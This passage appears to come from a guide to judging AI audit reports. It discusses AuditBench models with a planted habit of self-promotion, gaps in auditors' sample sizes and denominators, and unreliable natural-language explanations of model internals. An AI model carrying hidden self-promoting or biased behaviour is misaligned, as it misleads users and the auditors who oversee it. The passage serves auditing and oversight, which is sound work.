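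Readers also need to know what behaviour the test models had. AuditBench, for example, includes models with a planted habit of promoting themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their AI investigator reliably identified this habit by chatting with the models, because it showed in their everyday replies. A tool that detects this self-promotion may still miss favouritism that appears only when two products are equally good.

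> We found no biased advice.

The auditor reports that it found no biased advice but doesn't say how many prompts it sent. If it sent only 20, the true rate of biased advice could be as high as 14%.

The denominator should also include only replies that could have contained the bias. In the study by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, 136 of the 836 replies from consumer products recommended no product or brand. If a model declined to recommend anything in 1,200 of 2,000 replies, only 800 would count, and the upper bound would rise to about 0.4%.

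> The model's internal states show that it was "looking for the best phone for this buyer".

Here the auditor quotes an NLA without giving its rate of false claims. Readers may doubt a reassuring quotation like this one less than an alarming one, but it is just as likely to be made up.

Some auditors may give the NLA's reconstruction score instead, but a good score doesn't show that a particular claim is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes a test on a released NLA in which the researcher changed specific claims in its descriptions, one at a time. Changing a claim detectably affected the reconstruction in only about 2% of cases. The test probably undercounts the claims that matter to the reconstruction.

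A reader who spots any of these defects should ask the auditor for the missing figure. An auditor who has the figure can add it in one sentence. If the auditor doesn't have it, the reader should give the result little weight.
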